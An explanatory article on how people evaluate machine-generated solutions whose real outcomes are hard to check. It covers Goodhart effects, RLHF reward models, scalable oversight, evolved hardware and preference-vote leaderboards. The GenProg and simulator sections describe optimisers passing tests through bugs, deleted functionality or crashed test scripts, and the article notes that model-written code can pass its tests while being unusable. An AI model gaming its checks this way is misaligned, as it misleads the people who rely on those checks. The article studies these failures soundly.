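# Human evaluation of machine-generated solutions when real-world outcomes are hard to check

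## What makes a machine's solution hard to check?

In human evaluation of machine-generated solutions, people judge what a computer system has produced, either to decide whether to use it or to train the system further. The work may be medical advice, an engineering design, a program, a proof or a long series of actions on someone's behalf. Some of it is easy to check, such as whether a program sorts a list correctly. But much of the work people most want to hand over has no such test, because its effects arrive years later, mix with the effects of other things, or would be dangerous to discover by trying. People then have to judge the work by how good it looks before its effects are known.

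Suppose someone asks whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One answer is to keep the glasses, because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another is to have the surgery, because over ten years it will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, built a 2019 talk around this example. Both answers are relevant and plausible, but the written version, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, points out that the person asking knows too little about the surgery or the experts to choose between them. The right choice also depends on how much this person minds wearing glasses, so even an eye surgeon could not judge the answers from the medical facts alone.

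Each of the two answers is a *solution*, meaning whatever a system produces to meet a request. The *outcome* is what happens in the world when someone uses the solution. In this case, it is the patient's eyesight, any complications and the money spent over the following decade. An *evaluator* is a layperson or expert who judges a solution. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the outcome, such as a test score, a simulation result or the evaluator's own rating.

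People use proxies because outcomes are expensive to observe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has run experiments on whether a language model can help a person with a scientific task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such experiments as a direct way to answer the question, but slow, costly and hard to run at scale. Automated question-and-answer tests are much easier to deploy, but a good score on them is harder to interpret.

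### Obstacles to checking an outcome

The most obvious obstacle is delay. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which can be proposed in a sentence but would take years to test for benefits in a general population. Stuhlmüller makes the same point about charitable programmes, whose results may take ten years or longer to appear and may be hard to interpret even then.

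Other causes can also hide a solution's effect. Suppose a shop follows a machine's advice to cut its prices in December, and sales rise. The advice may have helped, but sales usually rise in December, and a competitor may have closed that month. A company can easily observe its revenue, and Ought lists increasing revenue among the tasks whose success is easy to observe. It is much harder to tell how much of an increase came from the advice.

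Even when an outcome has no other apparent cause, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. For example, a patient who has eye surgery can't find out how the next decade would have gone with glasses instead. A randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance, can estimate the average difference in outcomes between patients who had surgery and patients who did not, but it can't show how any one patient would have fared with the alternative. Trials are also little help with one-off decisions, such as whether two particular firms should merge.

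An evaluator may see the outcome but lack the expertise to interpret it. For example, a patient whose vision is blurred shortly after an eye operation may be unable to tell whether this is part of normal healing or the start of a complication.

The quantity of a machine's output can also make it hard to check. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. If a system produced 1,000 reports a day and each took a reviewer 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour days, not counting the time needed to check sources.

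Finally, testing a solution may itself do harm. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares training a money-making AI on the value of a virtual trading wallet, the value of a real one, and the valuation of a whole company. Each successive option gives more direct feedback but carries more financial and legal risk. Griffin doubts that any reasonably safe feedback exists for some questions, such as what a vastly superhuman AI with harmful goals would do if released.

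These obstacles affect training as well as use. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", on which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
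- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Tasks with delayed or confounded outcomes lack the second and fourth properties, respectively. Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have so far solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, by his own account, a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Still, progress does seem to come faster where solutions are easy to check.

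Preparation can remove some of these obstacles. An answer key makes a competition problem easy to mark, and a good set of test cases spares a reviewer from reading code line by line. But no preparation can show what would have happened to a patient who had been treated differently. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects for a similar reason to treating "hard to verify" as one natural category, likening it to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A comment published with the post predicts that AI will take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

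### Stuhlmüller's dilemma

Stuhlmüller argues that when a result is too remote to check, checking the reasoning behind it fails too. People delegate questions to experts because the experts have more knowledge, context or capacity than they do, and the same gap prevents them from following the experts' work in full.

Stuhlmüller asks whether an evaluator can set things up so that experts who care only about the score the evaluator gives them are as helpful as experts who really want to help. The score might be payment for a human expert or a reward signal in training for a machine. This assumption about motive is deliberately severe, and Stuhlmüller says that one will probably have to assume more about the experts in the end. It is still a reasonable starting point for machine learning, because training adjusts a system towards whatever earns a higher score.

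In many cases, the score doesn't measure what people want from a solution, and this problem exists before anyone looks at an answer. Ought contrasts persuading Bob to buy a book, where a sale shows success, with finding a book that will help Bob, where someone first has to work out what he needs. Similarly, a social network can easily maximise the time readers spend on a page, but one would want it to maximise the value of that time to them, which nobody can measure directly.

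One reply is that checking is often easier than doing. A completed Sudoku takes moments to check, however long it took to solve. The French AI safety centre CeSIA makes this argument in its online textbook, and CeSIA's *Oversight* links it to P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science which holds, roughly, that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. If checking is easier in general, people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

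The reply works for problems that come with a quick checking procedure, and P ≠ NP concerns only those. Proving P ≠ NP would not provide such a procedure for the laser-surgery question, though parts of that question are easy to check. If an expert reports which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, anyone can check the report by reading the posts. Ought proposes factored evaluation, an attempt to build judgements of hard questions out of small ones like this.

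### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Researchers often describe these differences with two terms from a 2024 essay by Jan Leike, who works at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from AISI (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), defines both terms. A *crisp* task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A *fuzzy* task, such as saying what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Tasks can fall anywhere between the two.

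Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though hardly anyone can write down an exact rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore define a narrower class, the *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought must carry light waves. Physicists widely believed in it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it.

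Agreement among evaluators is good evidence only when they don't systematically err in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 101 evaluators independently judge a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each evaluator's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding more evaluators will lower that figure further. In physics, experiments eventually exposed the shared error, but evaluators in a field without a safe or decisive experiment may continue to agree on a wrong answer.

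The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* uses "fuzzy" more loosely than Leike does, calling a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. By that definition, spotting a bus is barely fuzzy. Leike's sense is more useful because it separates whether anyone can state the standard from whether people judge well without one.

### Systems that accept any text and take any action

The author of a sorting program can say in advance what a correct result looks like for every list, but a general-purpose assistant accepts whatever a person types. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10^94 possible requests that are exactly 20 of them long. Most of these requests are gibberish, but there are so many that any test set covers only a tiny fraction of them.

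Testing can still be useful despite this. Pollsters learn about millions of voters from a thousand, and the same statistics apply to a machine if the tests are a random sample of real use. If a system passes 3,000 such tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one request in 1,000. But at a million requests a day, that bound still allows about 1,000 failures daily, which may be tolerable for restaurant tips but not for drug doses. The bound also doesn't apply to requests unlike those in the sample. Users bring new kinds of problems, and some deliberately search for inputs that make the system misbehave.

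A check has to show more when someone may deliberately search for flaws. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly verify is working. This is fair if "working" means that the pages load. But CeSIA observes that making sure software is secure against all possible attacks can be harder than writing it, because a single hole is enough for an attacker, so the person checking must rule out every one. Testing covers only particular situations, so a guarantee about every situation requires a proof, which in turn requires an exact statement of what counts as correct.

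A statement of what counts as a good solution is hardest to write when the system takes actions as well as giving answers. In Go, counting territory settles who won, whatever moves the players made. But a software agent asked to arrange a business trip might be able to send email, spend money and change calendar entries. A checklist for the trip might require a valid ticket and a hotel near the meeting, but it probably won't forbid cancelling a colleague's booking to free a room, because its author never thought of that. The effect of an action can also depend on earlier ones. Whether deleting a file is harmless or serious, for example, depends on whether it was backed up first. The evaluator would therefore need a standard that covers sequences of actions nobody has yet imagined.

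### How a score changes what a system produces

People often use judgements of a solution for more than accepting or rejecting it. In two widely used methods, a score determines what the system produces next.

A *genetic algorithm* searches for good designs by imitating natural selection. The programmer first chooses how to represent candidate designs as strings of values (for a fan blade, these might be widths and angles). The computer generates a population of candidates, often at random, and tests or simulates each one. A *fitness function* turns the results into a score. The algorithm then replaces the worst candidates with new ones made by combining parts of two of the best and adding small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. In some versions, a person scores the candidates by looking at them, sometimes just by choosing the better of two. Only the score represents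 the designer's purpose, and sometimes it does so completely. Wei cites a problem given to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches by guess-and-check, which was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. There, the size of a valid packing is exactly what the mathematician wants to know. For a fan blade, though, the simulated airflow is only a proxy for how the fan will perform in a building.

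*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies a score to a model that has already learned to produce text. People compare pairs of the model's answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a number, r. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

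$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so that, to take invented values, rewards of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the person picks A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The text-producing model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward model can score far more answers than people could ever read. In this basic form, though, the outcome plays no part. If the people comparing answers about eye surgery tend to prefer the more confident one, the training will favour confidence, whatever later happens to the patients' eyes.

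RLHF therefore depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. CeSIA describes its aim as accurate human feedback, both during training and after release, even on tasks too complex for the best human experts. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that his team had not made much headway on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. He was unsure why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have correct answers do not benefit from reasoning, so the team's techniques have little to improve.

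To measure whether a method helps people judge solutions, researchers need to know the right answer, but they don't know it for the tasks that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist cannot. The specialist supplies the correct verdict, and researchers measure how much closer the method brings the non-specialist to that verdict.

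## What do evolved designs show about judging a solution by its score?

A genetic algorithm keeps the candidates that score highest. Some score highly because they are good, and others because the score happens to overestimate them. A score can therefore be accurate on average across all candidates and still be too high for the winner. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of decision-making agents, explains that an unbiased estimate stops being unbiased once we select the candidate with the highest estimate. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

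### The best of 100

Suppose that each candidate has a true quality, Q, and that its score, S, is the quality plus an error, E:

$$S = Q + E$$

Let Q and E be independent, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score among 100 candidates therefore averages about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5.

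Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score of 3.5. If someone scored the winner again with a fresh error, they should expect only about 1.8. The search was still worthwhile, because a candidate picked at random has an average quality of 0. With an error-free score, the search would have found a candidate with a quality of 2.5.

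When the variances differ, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is

$$E[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s$$

where σ² stands for a variance. If errors have a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the winning score is quality. Searching harder doesn't change this fraction. With equal variances, the best of 10,000 candidates scores about 5.4, of which 2.7 is quality, so the winner is better than the best of 100 but the score also overstates its quality by more.

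Evaluators' errors can also be related to quality. For example, evaluators may most overrate answers that sound confident because their writers missed the difficulties. If the errors are large enough and tend to favour bad candidates, choosing the candidate with the highest score can be worse than choosing at random. The table gives illustrative results for choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, where quality always has a standard deviation of 1.

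| Errors | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation 1, independent of quality | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Standard deviation 2, independent of quality | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation 2, correlation with quality −0.5 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation 2, correlation with quality −0.8 | 3.4 | −1.1 |

All of these errors are normally distributed, so very large ones almost never occur. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces them much more often. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has far thicker tails. With Cauchy errors, the winning score among 100 candidates is typically around 46, and the winner's quality averages less than 0.1. Almost any candidate can win if its error is big enough, so the winner is hardly better than a random pick.

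Several papers work out when this happens. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if independent errors have thin enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as the required score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect for normally distributed errors, but a possibly catastrophic one when the thickness of the tail varies with quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that even in the mild case, the correlation between score and quality among candidates above a score threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. A score that sorts a whole population well may therefore be of little use for choosing among the top-scoring candidates.

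Scoring the winning design again exposes random errors, but not errors built into the measure. If a simulator has a bug, a design that benefits from it will receive the same undeserved points every time.

### Simulators and the reality gap

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects some of the many stories that researchers in evolutionary computation have about such bugs. One simulator calculated movement in small time steps, using a simple method that worked well for typical motion but built up errors when motion was fast. Evolution in this simulator produced creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly. Another simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, and its creatures evolved to have only a few cells. Creatures that happened to trigger these faults scored higher and left more descendants, without needing to understand the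 program.

*Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure *extremal*. The score tracks the goal for ordinary candidates but stops tracking it at the extremes that a search reaches. This is harder to anticipate than random error because the change can be sharp. A programmer who had tried the twitching simulator only on normal walking would have had no reason to distrust it.

The *reality gap* is the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in the real world. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports an example from earlier experiments with a four-legged robot. A controller optimised only in simulation moved the virtual robot 1.29 metres in ten seconds, but the real robot only 0.41 metres.

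Better simulators can narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) points out that complex ones are slow and that even the best cannot be perfectly exact. Speed matters because evolution needs many tests. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) puts a typical run at hundreds of thousands of fitness assessments.

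An easier remedy is to add random noise to the simulation. If a simulated sensor returns a slightly different value on each trial, a controller that depends on one exact value will lose points. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey set out to test claims about this remedy with a detailed simulation of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. Controllers evolved with suitable levels of noise have since worked on real robots. A later version of the idea, *domain randomisation*, varies features of the simulated robot and its surroundings during training. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes training with such variation as one of the most common approaches today. A person still has to choose what to vary, and a flaw present in every version of the simulation would continue to give the wrong controllers high scores.

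Physical trials can reveal a flaw that nobody anticipated. In the *transferability approach*, the algorithm occasionally runs a candidate on the real robot and measures how much its behaviour differs from its behaviour in simulation. It then searches for controllers that perform well and behave similarly in both. For the four-legged robot, this took 11 physical tests and 200,000 simulated ones. At ten seconds each, 200,000 physical tests would have taken 23 days of continuous walking.

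*Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) shows that evolution can improve a robot's design using physical experiments alone, without a simulator. But *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) lists the drawbacks of physical experiments, which include few trials, worn hardware and robots that break while trying out bad ways to move. A laboratory floor may also differ from the place where the robot will work, so even physical test results can differ from the robot's performance in use.

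### A circuit evolved on a real chip

An experiment at the University of Sussex shows how closely a design can fit the conditions of its test. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. The circuit had no clock and no outside components for timing the tones, and many people thought the task was impossible.

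For each test, equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the chip's output voltage. The fitness function rewarded a large difference between the average voltages for the two tones. An earlier version measured only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, and evolution made no progress because small improvements did not raise the score. Thompson also had to calibrate the formula so that circuits that simply copied the input to the output would score zero. Without that correction, the search got stuck on them.

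Thompson ran a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks at about five seconds per test. The final circuit appeared to work perfectly. Only 32 of its 100 cells mattered, but some of those had no connected path through which they could affect the output. Performance still fell when he fixed these cells at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, effects that designers normally exclude.

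The circuit worked reliably across the 10°C range that the population had experienced, but made occasional errors when a light bulb heated the chip or open laboratory windows cooled it. Loading the same configuration into a different region of the chip reduced its fitness by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

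In this paper, Thompson tested the circuit on a second region of the same chip, but not on a second chip, where he expected trouble. The experiment is sometimes remembered as showing that the circuit failed on every other chip. As a remedy, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The fitness function would then represent the intended use more fully, though he acknowledged that no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

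### An antenna for a spacecraft

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) had an advantage over the robot experiments because engineers could state nearly everything they wanted from its antenna as physical measurements. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used simulation to evolve wire antennas for the mission's three small satellites, which launched on 22 March 2006. The fitness function multiplied penalties for weak signal in the required directions, for directions where the signal fell below the minimum, and for power reflected back instead of transmitted, and the search tried to minimize the result. According to SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software*, the first design took about ten hours of computing.

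While that antenna was in flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit. The satellites now also needed to send a signal directly overhead, where the four-armed design's symmetry left a blind spot. The antenna had met the old requirements, so the problem was what the score measured. The team changed the fitness function and the permitted shapes, then designed and prototyped a new antenna within a month.

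NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center then tested the antenna in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs reflected waves, and confirmed that it met the requirements. Linden and colleagues also compared it with a contractor's conventional antenna on a model of the satellite. Efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one conventional and one evolved, and 93% with two evolved. NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* calls the ST5 antennas the first computer-evolved hardware in outer space.

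The antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and an expert could not have judged it well by eye. The engineers could trust it because the chamber measured the performance they needed, independently of the simulator that had guided the search.

### Software patches that passed the tests

GenProg, a genetic algorithm for repairing programs, made random changes to faulty code and scored each version by the number of test cases it passed. It had no separate check like the chamber. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked all 414 reported patches.

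Only 110 of the patches gave correct outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed. Many test scripts did not check the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only whether the program ended with the code that normally signals success. In tests of the programming language PHP, the script that judged each patch ran on the patched version of PHP, so a patch could interfere with its own test, and some patches passed because they crashed the script.

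Of the 110 patches that did pass, Qi and colleagues judged five correct, and these repaired only two defects. All but six in effect deleted some of the program's functionality. Often, a single test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass. Some patches left programs unable to do basic jobs, such as decompressing a non-empty file. One removed a faulty security check and reopened a hole that let attackers run code. Code from language models can also pass its tests but be unusable.

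Better tests prevented the false repairs, but GenProg still didn't find real ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. They argue that the changes GenProg could make included few correct repairs, and that its score gave little guidance towards them. Most defects had only one failing test, so a candidate could get closer to a repair without raising its score.

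Human judgement had not caught the problem either. An earlier study found that developers could maintain a sample of GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues note that the study does not indicate whether any developers thought the patches were wrong. Code that does less is easier to maintain, so the developers may have answered the question they were asked accurately, but someone still had to check whether the program did its job.

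### When a person supplies the score

For some solutions, nobody can write a fitness function at all. There is no formula for whether a melody is pleasant or a face looks cheerful. *Interactive evolutionary computation* puts a person in place of the formula. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, traces it to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like drawings by repeatedly selecting forms and mutating them. SBART, a later program for making abstract pictures, works as follows:

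1. The computer generates 20 equations, each of which turns the position of a point on the screen into a colour.
2. It displays the 20 resulting pictures.
3. The user selects the ones they like.
4. The computer combines and mutates the equations behind those pictures to make 20 new ones.
5. The user judges the new pictures, and the cycle continues until one is satisfactory.

In other systems, the user rates every candidate. When the aim is to please that user, the rating is very close to the outcome itself. It is a weaker proxy when the user judges something they can't perceive, such as whether an attractive bridge will stand.

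The person's endurance limits the search. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations. The population also has to be small enough to fit on a screen or, for sounds, which people must hear one at a time, small enough to remember. A person who judges 20 candidates in each of 20 generations makes 400 judgements, while Thompson's equipment ran about 250,000 evaluations. But matters of taste need less precision, since any picture that the user can't tell from the best one is equally good.

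Attention also changes during a session. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024), software designers mostly agreed that they had paid more attention at the beginning, and they spent less time on each evaluation as the session went on. They also became better at reading the designs, which may explain some of the change. Either way, scores from the first and last rounds aren't fully comparable.

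Researchers have tried to reduce the effort of judging. Takagi reports that rating on five or seven levels instead of 100 significantly reduced fatigue, and that the loss of precision did little harm within 20 generations. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues asked users only every few generations to choose the best of a small subset of a large population. This cut the number of evaluations tenfold compared with a standard system using a small population.

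A more ambitious method trains a *surrogate model* to predict the user's ratings. One system that Takagi describes predicts scores for 200 candidates and shows the user only the ten with the highest predictions. The search can cover many more designs for the same human effort. However, the surrogate makes errors, and some of the ten are there because it overrated them. The user can reject these, but can't choose a good design that the surrogate left out. If the surrogate replaces the user in later generations, nobody corrects its mistakes.

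Surrogates that predict a user's ratings have been hard to train. Simple ones compare designs by the numerical distance between their settings, which ignores, for example, that eyebrows and mouths affect a face's expression more than hair does. Users also judge each design relative to others in the same generation, so the same design may get different scores early and late. Takagi describes displaying designs in order of predicted rating, which did well in simulation but did not significantly reduce fatigue in tests with people. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, add that a short session yields too few ratings to train an accurate neural network. One proposed solution is to start with the model of the past user whose ratings best match the current user's.

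*QUIVER* (2026) instead lets the algorithm decide when a question is worth asking. A simulation modeled fatigue by raising the penalty for some questions as more of them were asked. The total number of questions fell from 159 without fatigue to 70 at the highest level, while average regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, rose from 0 to 0.14. The results varied widely over only five runs, and the fatigue was simulated with a formula, so they show a trade-off but not how large it would be for real people.

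### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Since 2025, language models have taken over much of the work of proposing candidates. In Google's AlphaEvolve, a user provides a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. A language model then rewrites existing programs, and it can make larger and more sensible changes than random mutation can. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system compiles and scores each new program and returns only the highest-ranked correct ones to its database. AlphaEvolve can also keep separate subpopulations, or preserve programs that differ in properties such as length, to avoid settling on one idea too early.

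Google has applied AlphaEvolve to data-centre scheduling, chip circuits, the training of language models and matrix multiplication. In mathematics, the program it evolves is often a search method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the evaluator gives such a program a fixed amount of time and scores it by the best mathematical object it finds. It doesn't matter how the program found the object, because the evaluator can check the object directly.

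AlphaEvolve is closed-source, but developers soon built open alternatives, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another and compares it with those two using matched settings and budgets, but has to rely on published figures for AlphaEvolve. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites a more recent system, EvoX, from March 2026. A better language model or search strategy can improve the candidates in any of these systems, but the choice between candidates still depends on the evaluator.

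*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) therefore limits the method to fields that have evaluators. It suits algorithms, proofs, compiler optimisation and benchmarks. Researchers can time a program that multiplies matrices, for example, and compare its answers with known results. The method can't rank answers about laser eye surgery unless someone first supplies a proxy. That proxy could be an engineering simulator, which would bring back the reality gap, or a model of human ratings, which would bring back the errors of a surrogate.

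Even where an evaluator is possible, writing one takes human judgement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They could often state a requirement only after seeing early results. Unlike SBART's users, they did not have to score every candidate, but they still had to inspect enough of them to find what the score had left out.

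## How do people grade open-ended text, and how reliable are the grades?

A reader's grade is the usual proxy for the quality of a legal memo or an answer about eye surgery. The reader might rate the text out of seven, check it against a list of criteria, compare it with a professional's work on the same job, or choose between two texts.

### Ratings

The simplest grade is an absolute rating, where an evaluator reads one answer and places it on a scale. Comparing average ratings assumes that evaluators use the scale the same way. If a strict evaluator gives one system's answers an average of 4 and a lenient evaluator gives another system's answers an average of 6, the difference may come entirely from the evaluators. Having every evaluator grade both systems removes this problem but doubles the work.

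An evaluator's standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models. Many of the models there are fixed versions that people judge for months, so a harsher verdict on one of them can't come from a change in the model. The paper concludes that people have become pickier. If standards rise, a 6 given in 2026 may describe a better answer than a 6 given in 2024.

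### Blind comparison

Comparing two answers avoids the need for a shared scale, because strict and lenient evaluators can both say which answer they prefer. Chatbot Arena collects these preferences as follows:

1. A visitor writes a prompt.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled A and B.
3. The visitor may continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad".
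4. The site reveals the models' names.

When people vote for the better of two answers, hiding the models' names keeps reputation from influencing the vote. But a preference doesn't show whether either answer is good. A model could win every comparison and still give dangerous advice if the other models' advice were worse.

Most leaderboards turn the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is also the formula behind the reward models described earlier. They usually put the ratings on the scale of *Elo* ratings, which come from chess. If the two systems have ratings R_A and R_B, then

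$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead about 91%. According to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Chatbot Arena first used "online" Elo scores, which change with each new vote. It later switched to Bradley–Terry scores, fitted to all the votes at once, because they gave better estimates.

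The formula assumes that one number can describe each system's strength. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 76% of the time. Voters with different tastes can break this rule. Suppose a third of voters rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of votes. The formula gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split for every pair.

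Small leads also take many votes to establish. Suppose a system's true win rate is 55%. To have an 80% chance (80% *power*) of telling this from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, we need about 780 comparisons:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

The table gives approximate results of the same calculation for other win rates.

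| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 |
| 64% | 100 | 98 |

These numbers are for independent comparisons. Twenty votes from one enthusiast contain less information than one vote from each of 20 people, because the enthusiast's tastes affect all 20 votes.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as to what it says. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured this on Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government launched in 2024. They analysed 137,293 votes in which a user preferred one of two French answers. To separate presentation from the model that wrote the answer, they added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

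$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \, \Delta f\Big)$$

Here β is the strength of each model, and σ converts the total into a probability. Δf is the difference between the two answers in a feature f, such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with each additional standard deviation of a feature.

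| Feature | Measured alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more headers, lists and bold text, and the data can't fully separate the effects of features that occur together. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%.

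These effects are small in a single vote. An 11% rise in the odds raises a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%. But a model that formats heavily gets this advantage across many votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and one fell 48.

The adjusted ranking is not clearly better. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can help a reader find the main point, so the adjustment may remove some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that adjusting gave a better measure of capability. They recommend publishing the two side by side. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.ai, instead made a style-adjusted ranking its default view in May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026). It adjusts for length, headers, list items and bold text.

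The design of the task may also reduce these effects. In *SocialArena* (2026), evaluators compared role-playing answers using detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. However, the answers were short, which left less room for length to matter.

There is less evidence on how a confident tone affects grades. *SocialArena* lists tone and confidence among the biases discussed in earlier work, but its task avoids them, so it doesn't estimate how large they are. Compar:IA's formatting and language measures don't capture confidence either, because an answer with no bold text can still sound overconfident.

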